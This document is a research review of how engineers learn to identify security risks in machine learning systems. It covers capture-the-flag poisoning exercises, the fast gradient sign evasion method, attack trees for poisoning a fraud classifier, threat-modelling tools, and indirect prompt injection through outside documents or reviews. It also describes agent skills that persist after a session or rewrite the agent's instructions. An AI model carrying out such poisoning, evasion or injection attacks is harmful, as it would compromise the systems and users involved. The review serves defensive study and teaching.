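After training in adversarial machine learning, people score higher on quizzes, feel more confident and mention more specific risks. Nobody seems to have tested whether they also find more of the risks in a particular system, for example by marking their answers against an expert list. In the closest experiment, which comes from conventional security, students learned either to attack or to defend and then looked for planted flaws. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

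### Two capture-the-flag challenges

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the learner carries out an attack to reveal a hidden string, the flag. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* reports a survey of 12 professionals and a trial of two such exercises with 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. The students had 15 minutes for each exercise and received $50 for the hour-long session.

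Both challenges take place at a fictional bakery company. In the first, a classifier sorts sentences into six product categories and retrains whenever someone types in a new sentence. It starts with no data, and the student has to supply enough suitable sentences to raise its confidence above 80% on six test cases. The exercise shows that users can change a model through what they type, although it isn't an attack because the student is giving the model good data. Twelve of the 15 students found the flag.

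In the second challenge, the bakery uses the classifier in a chatbot that takes orders. The student plays a spy for a rival company, whose executives now want to sabotage sales of the best-selling cookie. To get the flag, the student has to send messages that make the chatbot mistake the cookie for another product. The chatbot adds its conversations to its training data, so this is a poisoning attack. None of the students succeeded, although 53% said 15 minutes was the right amount of time.

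The researchers asked students how far they agreed with four statements before and after the challenges.

| Statement | Change after the challenges |
|---|---|
| Machine learning is interesting and I would like to learn more about it | None (most already agreed) |
| Capture-the-flag exercises are a good way to learn security concepts | Slightly less agreement |
| They are a good way to learn about other subjects, such as machine learning | More agreement |
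| Machine learning and security are not correlated | More disagreement |

The researchers did not test whether chance could explain these shifts. They tested whether a student's field of study was related to liking this way of learning, and reported a significant result (0.006). But that figure is the probability of one exact result, not a p-value, the same mistake they made in their survey of professionals. Fisher's exact test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.07.

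Even if the shifts in attitude are real, they are weak evidence about non-specialist engineers. Ten of the 15 students specialised in information security and only two in artificial intelligence. About 93% had done capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises before, and the researchers had asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts". These students already cared about security and knew how to approach such a challenge.

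Agreeing with the statements also doesn't require any skill at finding risks. A data scientist could spend half an hour manipulating a classifier, conclude that machine learning and security are connected, and still not know how an attacker could reach their own model. Students who have just done such an exercise can probably guess which answer the researchers want.

Students had very little to identify in the poisoning challenge, because its description specified who the attacker was, which product to target, and that they had access to the training data. No student succeeded, even though the challenge required only something like the last of the five abilities involved in identifying a risk, which is confirming it by a test.

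### What learners know afterwards

Other studies measured knowledge directly. *Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) tested AdvEx, an interactive website that teaches evasion attacks on image classifiers. Its 12 participants, recruited at a university, had some experience of machine learning but almost none of adversarial machine learning, which makes them more like non-specialist engineers than the capture-the-flag students were.

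Participants learned about the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest ways to calculate an adversarial example:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image and L is the model's error on it. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would increase the error. The method changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error. In AdvEx, the learner sets ε with a slider and watches the accuracy of two models fall. Clicking on an image shows the added noise, the altered image and the model's confidence before and after the attack.

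Participants took a quiz before and after using AdvEx for an average of 16 minutes. You and colleagues excluded two people who had done badly on four basic questions about machine learning. Among the other ten, the average score on questions about the attack rose from 50% to 93%. The paper's t statistic of 6.48 implies that the average gain was about twice the standard deviation of the individual gains (6.48/√10 ≈ 2.0), which is a very large effect. Among all 12 participants, the average rose from 52% to 90%. Scores on the basic questions did not improve, so people hadn't just become better at taking the quiz.

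Some of this large effect comes from the study's design. The quiz covered exactly what AdvEx teaches, and participants took it immediately afterwards. There was also no comparison group, so a good article might have produced the same gain in 16 minutes. You et al. did not compare AdvEx with ordinary teaching because they see it as a supplement to lectures and reading.

Learning only this method could even encourage the common mistake of thinking that an attacker has to break in first, as several engineers in the interview studies believed. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, which few outsiders can obtain, but evasion by trial and error requires only queries. AdvEx can also demonstrate an attack that needs only queries, but the participants who took the quiz did not study that attack.

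A quiz also doesn't show whether people would think of an attack unprompted. For *Thinking Before Prompting* (Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Virginia Tech asked students at the start and end of a computer science course to name the security concerns around large language models. They analysed the answers of 244 students. The course covered security in three of its weeks, without any hacking:

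- In week 2, students learned about privacy, safety and the limits of the safeguards in language models.
- In week 3, they built a chatbot that imitated a well-known figure in computing, and read about lawsuits over chatbots used by minors.
- In week 6, they learned how language models can help or harm software security, including through data leaks and prompt injection.

Two researchers sorted the answers into 17 categories, assigning each answer to at most two. No answers were categorized as prompt injection at the start, but some were by the end, which is encouraging because developers rarely seem to think of prompt injection by themselves. Data leaks also came up more often, and fewer students said they didn't know.

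The researchers counted what students mentioned, whether or not it was correct. One student wrote at the end of the course that a user's chats stay in the model until someone deletes its cache, which is not how these models work. The study had no comparison group, and students who use language models every day could have heard of prompt injection elsewhere during the semester. The question was about language models in general, so a student who can name prompt injection may still not realise that an attacker could reach a shop's chatbot through customer reviews on the shop's website.

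### Training for people already at work

Published evaluations of training for practitioners are rare. One exception is *SecureAI* (Nazari, Chan-Tin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a workshop series funded by the US National Science Foundation. Each workshop combined an hour of lectures or expert discussion with an hour in the lab. Participants attacked models with and without access to the models' parameters, then added defences. Other labs covered subjects such as privacy, bias and secure deployment.

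The first run of the series had 12 workshops over six months in 2024, and five of the 26 people who enrolled completed it. For the second run, in early 2025, the organisers condensed the material into six weekly workshops, and 11 of 30 completed it. Half of the participants in the first run and 43% in the second already had formal cybersecurity training.

The second run included a 15-question quiz on AI security. The average score was 20% among the 19 people who took it beforehand and 56% among the five who took it at the end. The difference may not reflect learning, because the two averages don't compare the same people.

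The whole rise in quiz scores could in principle have come from weaker participants dropping out. The 19 people who took the first quiz averaged 3 correct answers, or about 57 in total. The five who took the quiz at the end got 3, 6, 7, 12 and 14 right, or 42 in total. If those five had started with the same scores, the other 14 would have had about 15 correct answers between them, which fits both the average and the median in the paper. That is an extreme case, and the five probably did learn something. But two of them said they had assessed threats to AI several times a week at work over the past year, so they may well have known more than most participants at the start.

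The evaluation by Nazari and colleagues can't support their conclusions that participants became better at identifying vulnerabilities and that the shorter format worked about as well as the longer one. Only two people answered the final survey of the first run. Each got 24 of 30 questions right, but the paper gives no starting score for them. One lab asked participants to identify the risks in AI systems and judge how likely and serious they were, which is close to the skill this report examines, but the researchers report no scores for it.

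The evaluator's notes are more useful for planning such a course. In the first two sessions of the second run, participants were not ready to use the lab tools, and some didn't know how to unzip a file. Two of the five people who completed the final survey gave the clarity of the lab assignments the lowest possible rating. One complained about having to pay for the computing power the exercises needed. Participants in a hands-on course can easily spend their time on software problems instead of attacks.

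Red-teaming, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave, can also make risks feel more real. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes sessions in which people from stereotyped groups tried to get harmful answers about their own group from a language model. One participant said that risks known vaguely from the media had turned into "concrete, visible threats". Another wanted red-teaming to be compulsory in the curriculum. But these participants were not engineers, and they were looking for prejudiced answers to their own prompts. An engineer who has done this may still not think of an outsider who hides instructions in a document.

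For prompt-injection games, in which players try to talk a language model into revealing a secret, nobody seems to have published an evaluation of whether players get better at finding weaknesses in their own applications. The same is true of commercial courses, although there are plenty to choose from:

- CISA's *Defending and Attacking AI and ML Implementations Workshop*, an online course in the US cybersecurity agency's training catalogue, covers attack methods and ways to build more resilient models.
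- Graduate School USA's *Securing AI/ML Systems* lasts twelve hours and ends with a threat-modelling workshop, in which learners list and rank the attacks a system faces.
- Macquarie University offers an online course with nine assignments. Its listing on Coursera advertises that 91% of learners "achieved a positive career outcome", which says nothing about how well they find risks.

### Reading a system instead of attacking it

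Learners can also study a system's weaknesses without attacking it. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a classroom activity in which students reviewed three skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. A skill consists of written instructions and settings, and sometimes a small program called a helper script. Students had to decide whether to approve each skill, reject it or require changes.

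| What the skill is for | Where the risk lies |
|---|---|
| Saving reminders about assignments | The agent adds the reminders to its own instructions, so they can change how it behaves later |
| Reducing the number of confirmations during routine maintenance | The agent may act without asking, and decides for itself which actions are related to the task |
| Showing unfinished tasks after a work session | The agent keeps running, and can keep reading the user's notes, after the session ends |

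Students first inspected each skill and wrote a recommendation. They then ran a scanner that looks for risky settings and instructions, revised their recommendation and discussed it with others. The researchers had deliberately made the helper scripts harmless. Students tended to read the script, find nothing wrong and conclude that the skill was safe. They knew how to review code but didn't consider what the written instructions allowed the agent to do.

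Of the 22 students in the two classes, 11 answered surveys both before and after the activity. They rated their own abilities on four statements using a five-point scale, and the average ratings rose from between 2.7 and 3.3 to between 4.1 and 4.4. Students' confidence before the activity was a poor guide to their ability, because they were most confident about deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill, and many of them then had trouble with this in class.

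Their written answers are better evidence of learning. Beforehand, only one of the 11 mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Seven said they would rely on other people's judgement, for example by checking where the software came from. Afterwards, six explained that a reviewer also has to check how the agent behaves. One wrote that "the code can be completely harmless" while the instructions are dangerous.

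This change could have come from the instructor, the scanner or the students' own inspections, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate their effects. One student learned only from the scanner that a setting called "persistence" would keep the agent running in the background. Some of the others only copied what the scanner reported.

Every student wrote down a recommendation before and after using the scanner, so the worksheets could be used to measure students' ability. Wen and colleagues did not collect them for this study, but they plan to in a larger one, which will also test students on unfamiliar skills. That test matters because all three examples in the activity follow the same pattern. A student who has learned to ignore the script and look for one suspicious instruction would do well on them but badly on a skill with a malicious script. The students were also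 taking cybersecurity courses, so engineers without that background might find the activity harder.

### Does practice in attacking carry over?

One argument for teaching people to attack systems is that it should change how they see their own. An engineer who has fooled a classifier may look at a payment form and wonder who could trick that system too. An objection is that an exercise tells the learner which system to attack and guarantees that the attack will work, whereas an engineer at work has to decide which of many inputs, if any, an attacker could use.

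No experiment seems to have compared teaching attacks with teaching defence for machine learning, but Martin Mink (not the Mink whose team interviewed freelancers on Upwork) did so for conventional security in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009). About 40 students took a three-day course at a university in Aachen, Germany, in 2007. Mink grouped them by prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to a course that emphasised attacks or one that emphasised defence. Both courses covered the same topics, but many of the exercises differed. In the unit on malicious software, for example, the attack group installed an advanced rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence, while the defence group practised searching for rootkits.

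At the end, every student took over as administrator of a computer on which Mink had planted 12 flaws. They included a user with unauthorised administrator rights, weak passwords and a hidden program that recorded network traffic. One was a fake, a file that made a scanning tool report a rootkit that wasn't there, to see whether students would believe the tool without checking. Some of the flaws required knowledge beyond the exercises. This is a much better test of identifying risks than a quiz or a survey of attitudes.

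The results leaned towards the attack group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two approaches may still differ in effectiveness, because with about 20 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for two versions of the same course. The versions also overlapped a great deal. Mink could not find suitable attack exercises on firewalls or defence exercises on web applications, so both groups did the same work in those units. Because everyone took one version or the other, the experiment can't show how much either helped compared with no training.

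*Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) also reports a tendency in favour of teaching attacks. It comes from the same research project, so it may not be independent evidence.

A larger study suggests the opposite, though it was not designed to compare teaching methods. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, analysed the work of 75 students in an introductory security class at New York University. Each student wrote a program to control who could read, overwrite or add to a file, then received everyone's programs and wrote attacks on them. The researchers ran all 325 valid attacks against all 61 working programs, a total of 19,825 combinations.

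Students who wrote good defences usually wrote good attacks too, but many good attackers wrote poor defences. This is probably because a defender has to anticipate many attacks, whereas an attacker can succeed with one good idea. Most students' success came mainly from a single attack. One of the best ideas was to open several files at once, because many of the programs assumed that only one would be open at a time.

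Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that students may benefit more from an emphasis on defence, but acknowledge that their results don't prove causation. Every student wrote the defence first, so the study can't show whether practising attacks first would have improved their defences. Stronger programmers may simply have done better at both defence and attack.

Judging engineers by the flaws they find in their own systems can be misleading, because a bad system has more flaws to find. In the same study, students who broke their own program had usually written a very poor one, and their attacks on other people's programs were among the weakest. To compare attack training with analysis, researchers would have to test everyone on the same unfamiliar system.

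Training may carry over less in machine learning than in conventional security. Mink's students examined a whole computer for several kinds of flaw, whereas labs on adversarial machine learning often give learners a model and a specific attack to carry out, so they practise calculating how to alter an input. That practice would help an engineer at the payments company with the fraud classifier test for evasion through the public interface, but it wouldn't help them notice that customers can poison the training data through the dispute form.

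Some courses do have students attack something they know well. *AI assisted Malware Analysis* (2020) describes a course in which students build malware detectors in the earlier labs, create adversarial examples that get past them, and then retrain the detectors on such examples as a defence. Because the students built the detectors, they know what goes into them, as engineers do with their own systems. However, the instructions tell them which attack to use.

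A small change would turn such a lab into practice at identifying risks. Before anyone runs an attack, the instructor could describe the whole fraud system and ask learners where an attacker could get in and what access the attack would require. The description should include some harmless inputs, such as the trial payments that never enter the training data. Learners could then test their suggestions by retraining a copy of the model with false disputes, and separately by sending it a thousand unusual trial payments. They would see that the false disputes damage the model and the trial payments leave it unchanged. The instructor could also score each learner's suggestions for recall and precision.

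## Can a questionnaire or a threat-modelling tool replace expertise?

Courses try to teach engineers about attacks, but with a questionnaire or threat-modelling tool, experts supply that knowledge and engineers only answer questions about their own system. In the best-documented trial of such a tool, four of seven people, one of them a pharmacist, produced lists that contained every threat the experts had found. But the lists had between 296 and 1,668 entries, and the researchers did not ask anyone to identify the threats that mattered.

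### Attack trees

The security specialist Bruce Schneier proposed attack trees in 1999. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below break it into conditions. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025) explain in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* that the conditions under a goal are joined by either AND, which means every condition must hold for the attack to succeed, or OR, which means one is enough. The conditions at the bottom are simple enough to need no further breakdown.

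A small tree for poisoning the payments company's fraud classifier through dispute reports might look like this:

- Goal: make the model learn from false labels and get it into use. All four conditions must hold (AND):
  1. Customers' reports decide how payments are labelled for training.
  2. The attacker can create false labels in at least one of two ways (OR):
     - by disputing honest payments;
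     - by sending suspicious payments between two accounts of their own and never disputing them.
  3. The false labels reach the training data without anyone catching them.
  4. The company releases the new model without testing it on payments whose labels customers can't influence.

The tree also shows which defences would stop the attack. If the company demands evidence for every dispute, it blocks only one branch of the OR, and the attacker can still use two accounts. The whole attack fails if staff reliably catch false labels before training.

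### ASRA-Q: experts write the questions, developers answer them

Drawing such a tree takes knowledge of the attack, but checking its conditions mostly takes knowledge of the company. Yajima, Inui and colleagues (2023), in *ASRA-Q*, divide the work accordingly:

1. For each attack method, an expert in machine learning security lists the conditions it requires.
2. The expert arranges the conditions in an attack tree.
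3. The expert writes a yes/no question for each condition.
4. Developers answer the questions about their own system.
5. The developers see the results of the assessment.

For the tree above, the expert might write these questions:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Do customers' reports decide how payments are labelled for training? | Yes |
| Can a customer dispute a payment without giving evidence? | Yes |
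| Can one person open two accounts and send payments between them? | Yes |
| Could a false label reach the training data without anyone catching it? | Yes |
| Do you release new models without testing them on payments whose labels customers can't influence? | Yes |

An engineer can answer all five questions without having heard of poisoning, because the questions are only about the system and the conclusion comes from the tree. That would help people like the engineers in the interview studies, who often knew who could reach their system but were wrong about what an attack required.

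The questions have to be worded carefully, though. If the last one were "Do you test new models before release?", the engineer would truthfully say yes. But the test set could contain the same false labels, and the questionnaire would then wrongly rule out the attack.

Yajima and colleagues asked some developers to try the method on machine learning systems of their choice. The developers found some vulnerabilities and commented positively in a survey. The abstract doesn't give the number of developers, and it mentions no comparison with an expert's analysis of the same systems or with developers who worked without the questions. The trial therefore suggests that developers can use the method and benefit from it, but it doesn't show what share of the risks they find. *A New Approach for Machine Learning Security Risk Assessment* (2022), which describes a forerunner of the method, reports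 only that the approach worked correctly in a trial.

A developer can know that an attack is possible without knowing how much it matters. *On the Risk Assessment Method against ML-specific Attacks for ML system developers* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a separate method for assessing the damage, also meant for developers without expertise in machine learning security.

### What one wrong answer does

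A tree's results depend on how accurately the engineer answers its questions. Suppose an attack requires five conditions joined by AND, all five hold, and the engineer answers each question correctly 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five answers are right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In the other 41% of cases, at least one wrong "no" removes a real attack from the results. With ten conditions, the engineer would miss the attack 65% of the time.

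The payments company's tree does somewhat better because it contains an OR. The engineer can wrongly answer one of the two questions about creating false labels and still reach the right conclusion, so the chance of finding the attack is 0.9³ × (1 − 0.1²), or 72%.

False alarms are much rarer than misses. If four of the five conditions hold and one doesn't, the engineer reports the attack only if they get that one question wrong and the other four right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. So a questionnaire that mostly reports attacks only when every condition holds tends to reassure people too much.

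One remedy is to have two people answer separately and count a condition as met if either says yes. If their errors are independent, the chance of finding the five-condition attack rises from 59% to 95%, while the chance of a false alarm rises from 7% to 18%. The extra false alarms are probably acceptable when each takes an hour to discuss. A second person helps less if both share a misconception, such as the belief that attackers always have to break in. Counting "I don't know" as a yes would also reduce misses.

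The 90% is invented for this example. Researchers could measure the real figure by having an expert answer the same questions after inspecting the system.

### ThreatFinderAI and the healthcare platform

ThreatFinderAI, described in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), starts from a diagram instead of questions. Users draw their system with a library of 72 symbols for things like training data and deployed models. The program looks up each item's threats in a catalogue. Users then filter the results, for example by whether a threat affects confidentiality, and decide which ones apply.

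To test the tool, four experts first analysed a platform that was being developed for sharing clinical data and training models on that data, and found 44 threats. Two of the experts specialised in conventional cybersecurity, one in AI security and one in data science. Seven participants then received a diagram and description of the platform, a video tutorial and written instructions. They placed symbols on the diagram, chose which security properties to protect, and ran the tool.

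*Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023) gives each participant's results. The table adds precision, which is the share of entries in the list that are among the 44 expert threats. Usability is scored from 0 to 100.

| Degree | Found all 44? | Entries listed | Precision | Usability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | Yes | 1,668 | 3% | 55 |
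| Data science | Yes | 901 | 5% | 70 |
| Software systems | Yes | 296 | 15% | 85 |
| Software systems | No: left out confidentiality | – | – | 52.5 |
| Information systems | No: used no symbols for data, artefacts or actors | – | – | 52.5 |
| Pharmacy | Yes | 1,232 | 4% | 75 |
| Law | No: used no symbols for actors | – | – | 45 |

Finding all 44 threats was easier than it sounds. The tool's catalogue of 96 threats includes everything the experts found, and the tool selects threats by a symbol's category, not its position. As Sharif acknowledges, anyone who put one symbol from each of the six categories anywhere on the diagram would have seen the whole catalogue, though Sharif deliberately didn't tell the participants this. Their perfect recall therefore reflects how well the catalogue was compiled and is only weak evidence that they understood the platform.

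At two minutes per entry, sorting the results would take about 10 hours for the shortest list and about 56 for the longest. Most entries must be repeats, since the catalogue has only 96 threats. Merging them would shorten the lists considerably but would remove the information about which part of the platform each threat affects. Even with the repeats merged, fewer than half of the catalogue's threats would match the experts' list. Some of the extra threats may be real ones that the experts overlooked, though Sharif doubts that this explains so large a difference.

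Von der Assen and colleagues conclude that people without security expertise can use the tool effectively to identify threats. They write that no participant reported knowledge of cybersecurity. According to Sharif, however, the participant with the 296-entry list had worked in IT security. The other successful participants were two data scientists and a pharmacist, and Sharif suspects that the pharmacist's result was a coincidence.

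The paper also says the results highlight the advantage of knowing about AI. Three of the four participants with practical or theoretical knowledge of AI found everything, compared with one of the other three. If knowledge made no difference, chance alone would favour the knowledgeable group at least this much 37% of the time.

The average usability score was 62, which the paper calls acceptable but Sharif's grading scale counts as a D. Several participants didn't know how many symbols to place or whether one part of the diagram could have more than one symbol. No group worked without the tool, so the experiment can't show how much the tool helped.

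Filters can make the output manageable. In a case study, von der Assen and colleagues used the tool for a legal advisory company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The company cared most about keeping customer data confidential. A few filters reduced the list to three threats: customer data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data appearing in the output, and theft from the customer database.

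But filtering can also hide an attack. The letters would draw on case files from an outside service, and the company paid less attention to these files because the data wasn't its own. Anyone who can get text into the files could attempt an indirect prompt injection. This threat is the one most specific to language models, but it didn't make the final list. An adviser would check every letter, which limits the damage.

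### Quicker lists and more exact trees

sAIfe sacrifices detail for speed. In *sAIfe* (2024), Messas describes a method with three steps. Developers draw their application, look up possible weaknesses in each of four areas (user interface, server, database and model), and collect the suggested remedies. Twelve developers in industry, most of them at a large multinational, tried it on an application that Messas provided. Most found it easy, needed around 15 minutes, and rated the suggested threats as good or very good. They did the second and third steps for only one of the four areas, so a full analysis would take longer.

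The developers handed in their work, but Messas reports only their opinions and times, not how many of their threats were correct. In Messas's own analysis of the same application, all 18 remedies available for the server applied, as did all 12 for the database and all 15 for the model. A list that applies in full doesn't help a team decide what to do first. The entries are also general, such as "malicious inputs can cause unwanted model alterations". At the payments company, someone would still have to realise that the dispute form is such an input.

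Messas also compared sAIfe with STRIDE-AI, a version of Microsoft's STRIDE method adapted to machine learning. STRIDE-AI gives the user a broad category, such as tampering, and the user has to work out how it could happen in their system. Messas calls this the hardest step, "requiring actual thinking", and considers sAIfe's ready-made scenarios an advantage. The scenarios save time, but they remove the step of connecting a general attack to a particular entry point.

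Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, go in the opposite direction and calculate how likely an attack is to succeed. The analyst collects published evasion methods in a table, works out a scenario for each kind of method, and turns the scenarios into a tree by following a fixed pattern. The probability of a scenario is

P = max(eᵢ · fᵢ) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

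Here eᵢ is how often method i fools the model in an experiment, and fᵢ rates how easy the method is to use, from 0 to 1. The formula takes the maximum because an attacker needs only one method and will choose the best (an OR). The p's are the chances of completing each conventional step, such as getting access to the model, and the formula multiplies them because the attacker needs all of them (an AND). If the best method fools the model 80% of the time, its ease is 0.9, and two conventional steps have chances of 0.1 and 0.05, then P = 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0036.

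Yamaguchi and Aoki tried this on three image classifiers. For one that sorts clothing, adversarial training, a standard defence, raised the estimated probability of a successful attack by half. It stopped most of the attacks that use a copy of the model, but made the classifier more vulnerable to a query-based attack, which was already the easiest route. Limiting queries cut the probability by a factor of about 37. A non-specialist with a checklist would probably have marked adversarial training as a remedy without checking further.

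These probabilities look more precise than they are. The researchers themselves assigned the conventional steps probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1, and they tested the classifiers on only 50 images. They also built all the trees and ran 13 attack methods in the process, so a team using the method would probably still need an expert. They acknowledge that the quality of an attack tree depends on what the analyst knows.

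The attack-tree format itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Schiele and Gadyatskaya gave 102 students, 53 with a strong background in computer science and 49 with a limited one, tasks with attack-defence trees, which also show countermeasures. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they used the trees or what they thought of them, and the trees they drew for scenarios of their own choice were of similar quality.

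With groups of this size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. An earlier comparison by Lallie and colleagues, which Schiele and Gadyatskaya cite, however, found that computer scientists did better with a related kind of tree. A student who can draw a good tree for a familiar scenario, such as a burglary, may still not know what a poisoning attack requires. The study better supports asking engineers to read and discuss trees drawn by experts than asking them to draw trees for attacks they have never heard of.

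### Language models that draft the threats

A language model can suggest threats to a system that no expert has examined. Wäspi (2025) added one to ThreatFinderAI in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*. The user supplies only a data-flow diagram, which shows how data moves between the parts of a system. The program retrieves relevant passages from a catalogue of threats, and the language model uses them to suggest threats. A separate step checks whether the suggestions are valid. Wäspi evaluated different models and settings through interviews and concluded that the approach can be valuable for both suggesting and checking threats.

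In principle, the separate check addresses the main weakness of the original tool, which listed every threat in a category whether it applied or not. But a data-flow diagram leaves out many of the facts that determine whether a threat applies. For example, a diagram of the payments company would show dispute reports flowing into the training data, but probably not whether one person can open two accounts.

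*THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) gets more of these facts by starting from the program code. The system, developed at Amazon Web Services, uses a series of language-model agents to read the code, propose threats, draw an attack tree for each threat, match the attack steps to catalogues of known techniques, and suggest remedies. In a trial on seven sample applications, including one for healthcare analytics and one using generative AI, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application.

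A panel of language models rated the results from 0 to 1, and human experts reviewed the ratings. Threats, trees and remedies scored between 0.63 and 0.68. Matching attack steps to known techniques scored only 0.29, because of one component that could be replaced. When the researchers gave the same language model the whole task in a single request, the matching score rose to 0.63 and the individual items were as good or better, but the longer process covered more threats.

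These scores measure the quality of what the system wrote, but don't show what share of an application's real threats it found. The catalogues used for matching also mainly cover conventional and cloud attacks, so the results may not apply to poisoning or model stealing.

Leo and colleagues don't assume that the user is a security expert, but they require an expert to review the output before anyone relies on it. The system can also pause at three points for corrections. At one of these, the user judges whether the threats make sense, whether any are false alarms and whether any are missing. A security expert can do this much faster than they could write 12 attack trees, but an engineer without that background may not be able to do it.

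### Can a non-specialist tell a good list from a bad one?

None of these trials directly tested whether a tool can replace expertise. Participants in the ThreatFinderAI trial generated lists of threats but didn't have to sort them. Developers in the sAIfe trial gave their lists high ratings, but people can be satisfied with a list that has serious gaps, especially if they have never seen a better one.

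Other studies provide only limited evidence. In the survey of 139 practitioners, respondents rated an impossible attack as less relevant than the real ones. However, some students who reviewed add-ons for AI agents just copied a scanner's findings.

Engineers are probably better at spotting a false entry than a missing one. If a list for the payments company includes poisoning through trial payments, the engineer only has to check whether that route exists. But if the list omits the dispute form, the engineer has to think of it unprompted, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

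An experiment could measure both abilities. Researchers could take an expert list of eight threats to the fraud classifier, remove two, add four that are impossible in this system, and ask engineers to correct the result. The number of false entries they delete and missing threats they restore would show how far a team can rely on a tool without expert review of its output. Some participants should receive the unaltered list, so that researchers can see whether people also delete real threats.

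### Does a tool move expertise or hide attacks?

The case for these tools is that experts are scarce and most of what they know about an attack applies to many systems. An expert can write an attack tree for model stealing once, and many teams can answer its questions. Schneier recommended sharing libraries of attack trees for this reason. Tools are also easier to update than training. When a new attack appears, an expert can add a few questions, and every team that repeats the assessment will see them. Engineers who took a course two years ago would each have to learn about the attack separately.

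A team may conclude from a clean result that its system is safe, when the result covers only the risks someone thought to ask about. A questionnaire from 2021 probably wouldn't have mentioned prompt injection. The online shop whose chatbot reads customer reviews could have answered every question correctly and received no warning. A team with no questionnaire would have missed the attack too, but it might have kept looking or asked an expert.

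People can miss threats even when a catalogue covers them. Schiele and Gadyatskaya describe studies of LINDDUN, a method for finding privacy threats that comes with a catalogue of threat trees made by experts. Participants found the catalogue useful, and most of the threats they identified were correct, but they missed many others.

On the current evidence, a questionnaire is a reasonable first check for well-understood attacks that depend on plain facts about the system, such as who can send queries or who supplies the labels. It is a poor basis for declaring a system safe, particularly a new kind of system. Closed, specific questions make the most of expert knowledge, but at least one question should be open, to catch what the experts didn't foresee. An example is "Who outside the company can put anything, by any route, into the data your model learns from or reads?" At the payments company,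 the answer would include customers who file disputes, and at the shop, anyone who posts a review. An expert would then know whose access to examine, but would still have to judge what those people could do.

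## Do reminders, warnings and guidelines change what developers do?

A company can tell its developers to consider security, warn them about a bad choice, or give them written guidelines, instead of running a course or adopting a threat-modelling tool. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from conventional security, where researchers more often assign ordinary developers to different interventions and compare the results. In one experiment with 80 freelancers, 32 of the 40 who received no security instruction initially left users' passwords unprotected, compared with 9 of the 40 who received a one-sentence instruction. One sentence may not help as much with a machine learning system, because someone would first have to work out what to tell developers.

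### A task with a known answer

Many of these experiments ask developers to store the passwords of a website's users. The site should store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Before hashing, the program should add a salt, a random value that stops an attacker from looking up the hash in a ready-made table. The function should also be slow, like bcrypt or Argon2, so that guessing passwords takes a long time. MD5, an older function, is much too fast.

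Even before AI assistants, developers rarely did any of this unless someone asked. In an experiment by Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018), only 2 of the 20 participants who had not been told about security attempted a secure solution. Some developers also misunderstood the risk. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) quotes one who saw no reason to hash passwords because they would travel over an encrypted connection. That encryption protects a password on its way to the site but not in the site's database. The engineers who relied on logins to prevent evasion made a similar mistake, because they trusted a real protection to stop an attack it doesn't address.

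### Warnings about a manipulated assistant

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task under four conditions. In three of them, developers worked with an imitation of ChatGPT that suggested MD5, an insecure choice for storing passwords. The researchers studied three interventions: prompts to consider security, warnings that the assistant's suggestion was insecure, and password guidelines from OWASP and NIST. They looked at how developers responded to the insecure code and whether they believed it was secure.

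*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the interventions made developers more aware of security, and that the prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. But 32% of the developers who were notified about the insecure suggestion still accepted weak code. They wrongly believed it was secure, and often said they were confident in their choice.

Measuring how much the warnings helped would require knowing how many developers would have accepted the code without one. The 32% shows only that a warning can fail even when developers receive it. These developers weren't knowingly taking a risk, so explaining why MD5 is unsafe might have helped more than a stronger warning.

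The effect of warnings also varies in real projects. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* compares the security alerts and other measures that the code-sharing site GitHub has introduced since 2017. All of them significantly improved security, but some helped much more than others.

### One sentence of instruction

In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 80 freelance developers on Upwork between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned 20 to each of four groups. One group received no extra instruction, one had to use an AI tool of their choice, one had to store user passwords securely, and one had to do both. The security instruction read, "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely."

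The researchers scored each solution from 0 to 7, with points for measures such as hashing, a random salt and a slow function. A score of 6 met the industry standard, and 7 also required a function that uses a lot of memory, such as Argon2. The researchers then asked anyone whose solution left passwords unprotected to store them securely. The table gives the results before and after that request. Its second and third columns were counted from the published scores.

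| Instruction | Unprotected at first | Scored 6 at first | Average at first | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
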